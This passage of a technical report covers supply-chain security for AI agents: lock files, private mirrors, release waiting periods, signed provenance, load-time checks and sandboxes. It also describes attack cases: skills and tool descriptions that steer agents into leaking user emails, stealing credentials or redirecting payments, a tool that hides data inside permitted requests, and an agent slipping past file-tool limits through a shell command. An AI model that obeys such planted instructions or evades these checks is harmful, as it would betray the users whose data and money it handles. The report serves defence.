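In the last example, the password-stealing file reader reached the invoice agent because the agent could install anything on the public registry. A company that controls its dependencies lets the agent fetch components only from sources it has chosen, and its software rejects any file that does not match what the company approved.

This control can block a component before it runs, which an inventory cannot do, and it leaves the agent more freedom than a frozen configuration does. If the company's own package server holds ten approved file readers, the agent can still pick one halfway through a payment. The checks also take little computation, because software compares hashes, dates, sources and signatures without working out what a component does. It can therefore check every download.

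The best evidence for this approach comes from how bad releases spread. On March 31, 2026, an attacker used a stolen account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. According to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, the first public project upgraded to one of them within five minutes, through Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater. At least 895 public projects took a malicious version. Few of them probably needed the new release that night, and a simple rule against installing releases on the day they are published would have protected them.

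### Fixing the exact file

A lock file can hold a hash for each package as well as its version. For the local MCP server, the manufacturer would use one like this:

1. When an engineer approves the server, the package manager writes the version and hash of the server and all its dependencies into the lock file.
2. The engineer saves the lock file in the company's own repository.
3. At every later installation, the package manager downloads those versions and hashes each one.
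4. If a hash differs from the recorded one, the installation stops.

Keeping its own hashes protects the company better than relying on the registry's. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, publishes a hash beside each package, and its client program checks each download against that hash. But npm's *new pgp machinery* explains that an attacker who controls the connection can replace both the package and the published hash. The attacker cannot easily replace a hash that the company recorded weeks earlier.

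A lock file only protects against changes to packages that are already in it. If the agent runs an ordinary install command for a new package, the package manager installs it and adds it to the lock file. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to use a "frozen" mode, which installs only what the lock file lists.

Skills need particular care because their scripts may install packages. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script names a Python package but no version. When a reviewer reads the script, the package is harmless or does not exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the next run downloads it. The skill's files never change, so a hash of the folder would still match. The skill's author could prevent this with little effort by pinning the package.

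Some companies go further and copy the source code of their dependencies into their own repository, a practice called vendoring. Google, for example, keeps outside code in a "third_party" directory of its main repository and normally allows only one version of each package. A new version then appears as a change to the company's own files, which a reviewer can read line by line, and the code stays available even if its publisher deletes it. The danger is that nobody updates the copies. The vulnerable libraries that researchers found inside Jenkins plugins were copies of this kind.

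### Choosing the source

A private mirror is a package server that a company runs itself. The company's machines fetch packages from the mirror instead of the public registry, and the mirror supplies only what the company allows. Approving packages by name gives the company the most control, but someone has to review each request. The company can also set a general rule, such as "any package more than a week old with no known malware". A general rule suits agents better because it lets them use packages that nobody anticipated, but it also admits unreviewed packages.

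Mirrors for agent components have started to appear. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* announces a private registry for plugins, with signed versions that nobody can alter and a record of which machines downloaded each one. In Claude Code, the registry acts as the company's marketplace. JFrog sells this product, so its warnings about unmanaged plugins are also advertising. At launch, the registry did not yet scan plugins for known vulnerabilities.

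Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project that distributes agent skills, follows the foundation's release policy. The official release is a signed source archive on Apache's own server, and the marketplace entries only point to it for convenience. Projects that adopt Magpie fully also save a version pin in their repository and use software that detects when their copy no longer matches the pinned version.

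A mirror is only useful if the agent cannot go around it. One precaution is to build and install offline. The machine downloads everything from the mirror, checks the hashes, and disconnects before running any of the new code. A malicious installation script cannot download more code or send out passwords at that stage. The software company whose set-up scripts fetched programs from outside servers would have discovered these downloads at once, because the scripts would have failed.

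Few build systems work this way by default. GitHub is previewing a network firewall for its build service, but so far the firewall can only log outgoing traffic, not block it. Version 12 of the npm client, released in July 2026, is stricter. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the client no longer runs packages' installation scripts, or accepts dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses, unless the user allows them.

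The invoice agent needs a network connection while it works, to reach the hosted model and the bank-details vendor. The manufacturer can allow connections to those addresses and the mirror, and block all others. Otherwise the agent could download a file reader from a website.

### Waiting before accepting a release

With a waiting period, a package manager ignores any version younger than a set age. This gives scanners and other users time to find a malicious release and the registry time to remove it.

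Waiting before installing new package releases began as a way to avoid broken builds. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to Renovate, an update tool that added a delay in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours. Security later became the main reason. pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to the npm client, added waiting periods in September 2025, according to Willison (2026).

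Few projects used waiting periods at first. Tanaka and colleagues looked at 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 had adopted one by the end of April 2026. Most of those chose seven days. In July, GitHub made three days the default.

#### What a wait gains

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen accounts or publishing tokens. Half of them were online for about three hours or less. A strict one-day wait before fetching new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because none of those 40 stayed online longer than two and a half days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

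*Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites an earlier review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. These are attacks that somebody noticed and documented, which probably makes waiting look more effective than it is. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program used throughout Linux, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. The invented file reader, which stole passwords for three weeks, would also have outlasted a seven-day wait.

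If everyone waits to install new releases, there may be fewer early users to notice a problem. This matters less when automated scanners find the problem. Since September, maintainers who use npm's optional staging area cannot approve a release until malware scanning is complete, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). But scanners can miss new methods. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* notes that they detect an attack only if they have a rule for the signs it leaves.

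How the waiting period is set also matters for agents. Since version 11, pnpm has by default required releases to be at least a day old, but Santos-Grueiro points out that it will install a younger release if it finds none old enough. The default would therefore let in a package that an attacker created less than a day ago, since that package has no older version. If the user sets the waiting period explicitly, pnpm enforces it strictly.

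#### What a wait costs

A company that delays new releases also delays the fixes they contain. Suppose version 4.1 of a file reader has a known flaw and its maintainers release 4.2 on Monday to fix it. If the company waits seven days, its agent keeps using the faulty version until the following Monday, while attackers can read about the flaw.

The number of such flaws has grown quickly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by November 13. Another count had 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. At the 2026 rate, about 2,200 new vulnerabilities are published during every seven-day wait.

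Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026), found new evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4 for every 100 published, which implies that about 35,000 were published in total. Attacks on 116 of the 495 (23.43 per cent) had begun by the day of publication. About 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication.

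If the 200 include the 116, another 84 came under attack over the following month, an average of just under three a day.

| Waiting period | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 | Vulnerabilities under attack before the wait ends, of about 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 36 | About 119 |
| Three days | 40 | About 124 |
| Seven days | 40 | About 135 |
| 31 days | At least 40 | About 200 |

The estimate assumes that a fix comes out the day the vulnerability becomes public and that new attacks begin at an even rate, but attacks probably cluster in the first few days. A longer wait also extends exposure to the 116 vulnerabilities that attackers were already using.

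The two columns measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. A malicious release can harm anyone who installs it, while an exploited vulnerability matters only to people who use the affected product. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities in Garrity's report were in content management systems for websites, which the invoice agent does not load. Even so, the table suggests that three days is a better general setting than seven. Going from one day to three keeps out four more malicious releases but adds about five more vulnerabilities under attack. Going from three to seven adds about 11 more such vulnerabilities and keeps out no more malicious releases. The sample of attacks is small, and a few slow attacks could change this result.

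A company can avoid much of the downside of a waiting period by exempting security fixes. Dependabot does this by default, proposing them immediately. Some organisations need this exemption. CISA, in a directive that Garrity describes, recommends patching in as little as three days when there is evidence of exploitation or other signs of high risk. A seven-day wait with no exceptions would miss that deadline.

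However, the exemption works only once someone has identified a release as a security fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Java packages, found that maintainers sometimes release a fix before the vulnerability becomes public. Projects could install these fixes before disclosure, but they usually don't because they update on their normal schedule, and a waiting period delays them further.

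Attackers may be getting better at using the same waiting period. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare versions of a product and turn its patches into attacks. A fix that isn't labelled as a security fix could then reveal the flaw to an attacker while the manufacturer is still waiting. The manufacturer could run the same kind of comparison on the releases it is holding back, and let them through early if they appear to fix a flaw.

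### Checking who built it

Signatures offer a way to check a new release without waiting. Traditionally, a publisher signs files with a secret key that it keeps for years, and anyone who steals the key can sign malware with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids long-lived keys. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how it works when an automated build on GitHub signs a file:

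1. The build proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from GitHub.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a new signing key to that build process.
3. The build signs the file and attaches a record of the source repository, the exact commit and the build process.
4. A public log that nobody can edit records the signature and certificate.
5. The build discards the key.

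The customer then checks the signature, the log entry and the identity in the certificate. The identity check is essential because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature for their own build. If the accounting consultancy signs its skill this way, the manufacturer must specify which repository it expects the signature to come from.

The build record follows the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record can include the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of dependencies. SLSA also grades how hard the record would be to fake. At Build Level 1, a record exists, but the developer may have written it on a laptop. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key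 away from the project's build steps.

Even Level 3 does not show that the source code is safe. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own approved build processes.

Santos-Grueiro also tested an optional pnpm setting that relies on these records. It refuses a release whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. The setting would have stopped 17 of the 41 reconstructed releases, compared with 36 for a one-day wait. The 17 include all five that the wait missed, so the two together would have stopped all 41. But the setting checks only that a record exists, not whose it is, and the attackers behind 15 of the 17 releases had enough access to supply one.

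The rule also blocks legitimate releases. It prevented pnpm from installing 1.6 per cent of the most popular npm packages and 7.6 per cent of a sample of recently updated ones. One release of the semver package caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. That release was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, without a build record.

Checking for a particular signer is stricter, but it can produce many false alarms. A rule that compared the signer's full identity raised an alert for 75.8 per cent of packages with at least two signed releases, mostly because the identity includes a branch or version label that often changes. When Santos-Grueiro removed the label, the share fell to 13.9 per cent. A sensible rule for the accounting skill would therefore require a specific repository and build process but accept any version label.

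#### How long npm took

npm shows how slowly a large registry can adopt these practices.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The registry begins signing new package versions |
| July 2022 | The registry has re-signed every package, and users can check signatures with one command |
| 2023 | Publishers can attach a signed build record through Sigstore |
| July 2025 | Approved build processes can publish without a long-lived password or token |
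| May 2026 | Maintainers can require a second approval before a release goes public |
| July 2026 | The client stops running installation scripts by default |

In 2018, npm admitted that checking a signature by hand was inconvenient and promised easier methods "soon". Four years later, GitHub's *Introducing even more security enhancements to npm* (2022) announced a single command for checking signatures. The early signatures came from the registry, so they showed that nobody had altered a package after npm received it, but not who had built it. npm said it would like to let authors sign packages too. Five years after the first signatures, it added build records, which partly serve that purpose.

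Publishers then had to start using signed build records. By September 2026, according to Santos-Grueiro, 51.4 per cent of popular npm packages and 25.9 per cent of randomly chosen ones had them. The sample included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, so the share across the whole registry is probably lower.

Other registries introduced signing at different times. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) dates author signatures on NuGet, Microsoft's registry, to 2018 and signed build records on the Python registry to 2024. Cargo, the Rust language's package manager, still has no signing of its own.

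Skills and plugins could adopt provenance faster than npm did because Sigstore already exists. But many companies control how agents install plugins, so none of them can change the defaults for everyone as npm's owner can.

### Applying the practices to agents

Local MCP servers are the easiest case, because many are ordinary packages from npm or the Python registry and existing tools can handle them. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, helps users find servers by pointing to their packages or web addresses. It checks that a publisher controls the name it uses, but it doesn't host the code. The manufacturer still needs its own lock file and mirror.

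The closest thing to a common standard for plugins is Agent Plugins 1.0, a format that Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published in August 2026. Each plugin folder includes a short description file called a manifest. The specification allows ten fields in the manifest and requires only two, the plugin's name and an identifier for the version of the format. The plugin's own version number is optional. There is no field for a hash or signature, and if a publisher adds one at the top level, the agent's software must ignore it.

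*Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) explains that the Agent Plugins format deliberately leaves out installation, permissions and provenance checks. It calls this the right decision because a code editor and a managed business system have different obligations to their users. Google employs Hou, Wang and Blount and helps maintain the format.

A hash in the manifest would add little protection, because anyone who can alter the plugin can alter the manifest too. The hash needs to be in a lock file or catalogue that the customer controls. The format's lack of a common lock file is the more serious gap, because each company has to create its own or depend on a particular product.

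Hashing the plugin folder may also miss code that the plugin runs. Under the specification, plugins should keep installed dependencies in a separate data folder, which survives updates. One of the specification's examples starts a server with npx, which can download an npm package and run it immediately. The manufacturer also has to pin those packages.

In August 2026 security advice for plugin maintainers, Red Hat reported that Claude Code provides few checks of its own, with no central vetting, code signing, version pinning or content hashes. A user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is then on the publisher's main branch. Red Hat recommends installing from a tagged release where one exists, but JFrog warns that publishers can move tags, so a commit hash is safer.

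Model files are large but otherwise easy to handle. The manufacturer can pin the document classifier by commit hash and also copy the classifier's files to its own storage. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software, which hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes with Sigstore or an ordinary key.

| Practice | Skill | Plugin | Local MCP server | Remote MCP server | Model file |
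|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Possible, if it also covers packages the scripts install | Possible, if it also covers packages its servers download | Standard tools work | Tool descriptions only | Possible with a commit hash |
| Own copy or private mirror | Possible | Possible, and products exist | Standard tools work | Only if the vendor supplies the program | Possible |
| Waiting period | The company must enforce it | The company must enforce it | Standard tools work | Not possible | The company must enforce it |
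| Installation without network access | Possible | Possible once all dependencies are on hand | Possible once all dependencies are on hand | Not applicable | Possible |
| Signature or build record | Possible, if the author signs | Possible, but not part of the common format | Available for some packages | Cannot cover the code that is running | Possible, if the publisher signs |

### Remote services

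The manufacturer cannot pin the vendor's remote server, because it never receives the program and can hash only the tool descriptions.

Suppose the manufacturer hashes the description of the bank-details tool on Monday. On Tuesday, an attacker breaks into the vendor's systems and changes the program so that it always confirms the attacker's account number. When the agent fetches the description again, it hasn't changed, so the hash matches and the agent pays the attacker. Red Hat similarly points out that if a plugin contains a server's web address, the operator can change what the server returns without touching the plugin's repository, so nobody reviews the change.

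Hashing the descriptions is still worthwhile, because the manufacturer can block a changed one until someone has read it.

A signature from the vendor would not solve the problem. The vendor could publish its source code and a signed hash of the program, and the manufacturer could confirm that the two match. But the manufacturer would still have to trust the vendor to run that program and no other. The same applies to the provider of the hosted model.

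A Red Hat research project applies signing to cases where one agent calls another. It signs agent cards, the documents in which agents describe themselves and their abilities to other agents. The software that manages the agents checks that a card came from the expected repository and build process, and a separate system checks the identity of the program presenting it. Once the operator turns on enforcement, a card with a faulty signature never becomes active.

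The new signature check still accepts unsigned cards so that older agents keep working. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore omit the signature and avoid the check, though the separate identity check might still catch the change. Red Hat also acknowledges that neither check proves an agent can do what its card claims. The work is not part of a supported product.

If the bank-details vendor will not supply a copy of its program, the manufacturer has to check its answers as they arrive and limit the damage a wrong one can do.

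## The case for checking and confining components at run time

Approved baselines, inventories and private mirrors all depend on decisions that people make before the agent starts work. The case for run-time checking is that some of those decisions come too early. When the invoice agent picks a file reader halfway through a payment, nobody can know exactly what will run until it loads, so the decision to trust it has to wait until then. Oswal and Cadeddu similarly argue that nobody can write rules for every action beforehand, because a model chooses each action and fills in the details as it works.

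The argument also assumes that some decisions to trust a component will be wrong. The malicious packages of May 2026 had valid provenance, and a careful reviewer could have approved them. If every approval method sometimes lets in a bad component, the system should limit what a bad component can do, even in a frozen agent.

### Checking the component as it loads

A check at installation protects the accounting skill only until someone changes its folder. Software can detect later changes by hashing the skill again every time the agent opens it.

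*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system that checks skills stored on the user's machine before they reach the model. A registry that nobody can secretly edit holds the hash of each approved skill. When the model requests a skill, a separate loader hashes the local copy and passes it on only if the hash matches. The model cannot skip this check, because skills can reach it only through the loader. If it could, instructions in a malicious skill it had already read could tell it to load the next one unchecked.

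The researchers altered each of 50 clean skills in five ways, and the loader rejected all 250 altered copies. Any change to a file changes its hash, so this result mainly shows that the loader applied the check every time. The check itself took less than half a millisecond. With the registry lookup, loading took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the kind of registry.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a design in which each trusted signer can sign skills only up to a certain classification, and operators cannot load a skill above their own clearance. If any check fails, the software stops the load and writes an audit record. It locks the list of signers before the agent reads anything from outside, so a malicious document cannot add a new one. But the design checks skills at startup, so the manufacturer would have to extend it to components that the agent finds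 during a task.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking tool servers before every call. The agent's software would verify the server's signature and compare the tool's definition and dependencies with approved hashes. It would also check that the version number had not gone down, since an attacker might bring back an old version with a known flaw. These checks would not stop the vendor of a remote server from signing one program and running another.

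All of these checks compare a component with something that somebody approved earlier. A package the agent has just discovered has no approved hash, so the manufacturer can confirm where it came from but not that anyone has judged it fit for use.

Yang and colleagues want provenance to decide which tool an agent gets. A model often picks a tool because its description seems to fit the task. An attacker can write a description to match common requests, or register a package under a name that models tend to invent. Yang and colleagues propose a registry that verifies each provider's identity, and a separate program that matches the model's request to one verified tool. The proposal has no working system or test results.

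The registry would probably stop impostors and invented names. But if it held ten verified file readers, something would still have to choose between them, most likely by comparing their descriptions. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a manipulated agent can do harm with a genuine tool.

### Granting only the overlap

Suppose the accounting skill requests permission to read invoices, read purchase orders and send email. The clerk who runs the agent is allowed to read invoices, read purchase orders and make payments. If the system grants only the permissions common to both, the skill can read invoices and purchase orders. It can't send email, because the clerk isn't allowed to, or make payments, because it didn't request that permission.

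Each time a skill loads, SIGIL compares the permissions the skill declares with those the user holds. If the skill needs permissions the user lacks, SIGIL either prompts the user for further authorisation or cancels the load. When a task uses several skills, only the permissions that all of them declared are available by default, and anything else needs explicit approval. Without this rule, a skill that can only read invoices might cause the model to make a payment using another skill's permission.

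Shen and colleagues tested the rule with 33 malicious skills and report that it stopped 90.2 per cent of the attacks. They mention only one miss, though, which would make the figure 97 per cent, so the exact rate is unclear. The attack that got through used only permissions the system had already allowed.

A skill's own list of tools does not always limit which tools it can use. Xia and colleagues point out that in Claude Code, a skill's "allowed-tools" field approves certain tools in advance but does not block the others, so a manager cannot rely on it as a complete list of what the skill can do.

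Many components come with no list of the access they need. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write one for each of 296 popular MCP servers from its code and documentation. According to these lists, 83 per cent of the servers needed to make network connections, 74 per cent needed to read files, and about 80 per cent needed to read environment variables, settings that often hold passwords.

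The researchers sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted the list, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 did not reply. The paper's reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent is therefore based on 21 verdicts. Better evidence comes from a comparison with lists that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers, in which 787 of 816 entries matched. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which might stop a server from working but would not give it more access than it needs.

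### Running it in a sandbox

A list of permissions has no effect unless other software enforces it. A sandbox enforces the list by running the component in an isolated environment. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine, with read-only files by default, connections only to approved addresses, and limits on processor time, memory and disk space.

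Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A compromised agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access can escape the sandbox and reach the network that way. Credentials should be restricted too. A file reader doesn't need the ledger password, so the password should not be in the environment where the reader runs.

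AgentBound puts each MCP server in a container and gives it only the files, addresses and environment variables that the user has approved. When Bühler and colleagues ran malicious servers in it, AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that needed access beyond the server's permissions. For example, an altered maps server tried to connect to an attacker's address instead of Google's, but could not. Servers took up to about 430 milliseconds longer to start, but common operations took less than a millisecond longer on average.

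AgentBound installs a server's package before it applies the network limits. This would be dangerous for the invoice agent, because a malicious installation script could run with an open connection. Installing offline, for example from a private mirror, would avoid this.

### One package, from request to result

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice in an unfamiliar format, and the agent asks to install a Python package that can read it. The manufacturer allows new file readers from its mirror under certain conditions. Python packages don't declare the permissions they need, so the manufacturer has written one short list of permissions for all file readers. An installer program, which the model cannot change, handles the request.

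| Step | What the installer does | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Fetches one exact version and its dependencies from the mirror, without running them | The installer refuses the request |
| Verify | Compares each hash with the mirror's record and checks that the signature comes from the expected project | The installer deletes the files |
| Set permissions | Allows the package to read this invoice and write one text file | The installer refuses anything more, such as network access |
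| Run | Installs and runs the package in a new container with no network, passwords or ledger access | The installer stops the container |
| Record | Logs the version, hash, permissions and result where the agent cannot edit them | The installer discards the text |

Suppose the package is the password-stealing file reader from the earlier example, and nobody has discovered the theft yet. It passes verification because it is genuine. But the container holds no passwords and has no connection for sending them out. When the package finishes, the installer deletes the container and passes only the invoice text to the agent.

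If the installer refuses the package, the agent gets an error message and the invoice goes to a clerk. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a person who sees the error will stop, while an agent may retry over and over. Their system therefore keeps one entry for each type of unknown action instead of one for each attempt, so an agent stuck in a loop cannot fill the log. These entries also show where the rules are incomplete. If a dozen suppliers start using the new format, an engineer will see the refusals and can approve a reader for it.

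Oswal and Cadeddu are running four of their system's five parts in private pilots, though one of the four is only partly complete. They report no measured results. The fifth part, which is meant to check what an agent is made of, exists as a separate tool and does not yet affect whether the system allows an action. The pilots therefore do not test the decision that matters most for a new package.

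Recommendations differ on how much to record. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging every tool call with its full parameter values, which helps investigators spot attempts to inject malicious commands. Oswal and Cadeddu store only parameter names for unknown actions, because nobody has decided which values are safe to keep. The invoice agent needs both rules, because an investigator will want the account number from every payment, but a full log of calls to an unfamiliar tool might contain a password.

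### Harm within the permissions

The malicious file reader could still change the account number in the invoice text. It needs permission to write that text, so the sandbox would not stop it. Email tools pose the same problem because a sandbox has to let them send email. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a package called postmark-mcp that behaved correctly for 15 releases, then gained one line of code that copied every outgoing email to an attacker.

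AgentBound missed several attacks of this kind. In one, a time server's tool description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The server needed no forbidden file or connection, because the model would make the transfer with a different tool that was allowed to do so.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a signed and confined tool can leak data. The tool extracts text from documents by sending them to an approved outside service. It secretly keeps a copy of a salary sheet, and when the agent later gives it an invoice, it hides the salary data in the request to that service. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and addresses a tool may use, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial but missed the hidden transfer every time.

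The researchers also generated 91 variants of the attack. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

The proposed remedy is to control what data the tool can see. For each call, the system makes a fresh copy of the tool from an original that has never held user data. It gives the copy only the documents that the destination may receive, and destroys the copy afterwards. If a call involves destinations with different rights, each destination gets its own copy of the tool. The hidden code still runs, but it can't send the salary sheet because its copy of the tool never received it.

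Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with their defence. Data leaked in 5.9 to 74.5 per cent of runs with other defences and with a weakened version of their own. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Their defence works well against leaks, provided the owner labels the data correctly. It would not stop harmful commands to a permitted destination, such as a payment to the wrong account.

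For payments, the manufacturer needs to limit the action itself. It can allow payments only to accounts already in the ledger and have a clerk confirm any change of bank details by phone. It also needs to limit totals. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a series of actions can break a rule even when each one is allowed. Ten payments of €15,000 in one day would all pass a limit of €20,000 per payment, but a daily limit of €100,000 would stop the seventh. Lotfi and colleagues set out research problems but do not build a solution.

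The record can help prevent a second bad payment, although it explains the first only after the money is gone. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks an emergency stop before every action, so an investigator who finds one bad payment can halt the agent before it makes another. The customer can also check the signed log with separate software, without relying on the company that runs the system. That company could still rewrite and re-sign the log if it controlled both the database and the signing keys, but anyone with an earlier copy could detect the change.

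### Too many requests for approval

Many run-time systems refer uncertain cases to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, people caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6 per cent), according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published its figures while promoting a mode that asks for fewer approvals, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of manual review. Even so, a check that misses more than four-fifths of dangerous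 commands is a poor final safeguard.

The best reply is to ask for permission less often by running routine actions in a sandbox, where they can do little damage. Joshua Berkowitz reports that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by up to 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal testing. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Asking about something larger than a single command also helps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual requests. Instead of asking a clerk about every installation, the manufacturer could ask an engineer once whether the agent may use a new type of file reader, and list the reader's permissions on the same page. If the engineer is away, the installer should refuse the installation.

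SIGIL's permission check has a weak point, because a skill that requests excessive permissions may still get them if the user clicks "approve". The manufacturer should remove that option for the paying agent.

### Showing that the separation works

An applicant who relies on partitioning in an aircraft must show that the separation works. Agent sandboxes rarely come with comparable evidence. AgentBound's protection depends on Docker, the Linux kernel and the Python and JavaScript runtimes. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who exploits a flaw in Docker could bypass it. Their tests show that it stopped particular attacks, which is much weaker than showing that nothing can get through.

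A sandbox may also cover less than its owner thinks. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) running directly on the user's machine. To confine those too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or something similar. Xia and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested Deep Agents, an agent framework from LangChain. Its rules restricted the file tools, but the agent could get around them with a shell command. Requiring approval for shell commands closed the gap but added another request for someone to review.

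Formal proofs come closer to aviation's standard. Aun and colleagues prove that a destination receives only data it may see, assuming that the operating system, the software that passes on requests and the data labels are all correct. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a way to prove that a skill's script stays within its declared permissions. The agent's software repeats the proof at startup instead of trusting the skill's producer. If the proof fails, the software treats the permissions as declared but unproven and logs the reason. But a proof about a script does not cover what the model will do after reading the skill's instructions.

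Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their verification programs checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. It had treated the absence of errors as a sign that everything was fine.

The manufacturer can guard against this by testing its sandbox with a harmless package that tries to read a fake password, connect to an unlisted address and write outside its folder. It could run the test every night and after every change to the sandbox. If any attempt succeeds, the agent stops installing packages until someone fixes the fault. The test would catch a sandbox that was turned off or set up badly, but not an unknown flaw in Docker or Linux, so the ledger password is safer on a separate machine that never runs unfamiliar packages.

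## Whether an approval still holds when the component runs

An aircraft maker can rely on one approval for years because the aircraft keeps running the program that engineers tested, alongside the same other software and on the same kind of computer. The owner of an agent can't assume that conditions will stay the same. Someone may change a component after the review or add another that conflicts with it, and a language model may follow an unchanged component's instructions in a way the reviewer did not expect. The four positions differ mainly on how far the owner can rely on a decision made before the agent starts work.

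### Is the reviewed content what runs?

In June 2026 the security firm AIR reported a test in which a skill's approval no longer held when agents ran it. AIR had published a harmless skill, brand-landingpage, that helped users design a web page. According to The Hacker News (2026), a popular marketplace repository accepted the skill after a few days, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked it safe. That verdict was correct for the files scanned, but the skill sent agents to setup documentation on a website that AIR controlled. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page, and agents that followed the new version sent AIR their users' email addresses.

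AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills at the time. The weakness is better established. Trail of Bits, another security firm, had bypassed several skill scanners three weeks earlier. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced AIR's submission and its review on GitHub and found the skill file still online on September 23.

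Nothing checked the linked page when the agent read it. Hashing the skill would not have helped, because AIR changed only the page.

A link can also become harmful through no fault of the skill's author. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the security firm Manifold Security found some web addresses used as placeholders in examples were redirecting visitors to scams. These addresses appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub, so a reviewer would probably have thought them ordinary.

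Suppose the invoice agent's accounting skill links to a page of tax rates. During the review, the manufacturer can save a copy of the page in the skill's folder and block the original address. The folder's hash then covers the copy too. Someone has to update the copy when the rates change, but they can check the new page before the agent reads it.

#### The cloned skills

In August, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* disclosed a real attack. The attackers copied the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and offered them under a similar name on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On July 5, when the registry first showed installs, the skill files were still exact copies. On July 11, the attackers changed them so that agents could end up running code that stole passwords and access keys.

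By the day of the change, the registry showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills. By August 2 it showed more than 1.7 million for the whole family. The number of victims is unknown because these totals count installs of each skill rather than people, and users often installed the skills as a group. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

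In this case, the missing check was a new review when the files changed. The listing kept its name and install count, so the clean version's popularity made the malicious one look trustworthy.

The attackers also published two malicious Python packages. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. A seven-day waiting period would have let the altered skills through on July 18. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that the good results for waiting periods on npm may not apply to skill registries, where bad releases can take longer to detect.

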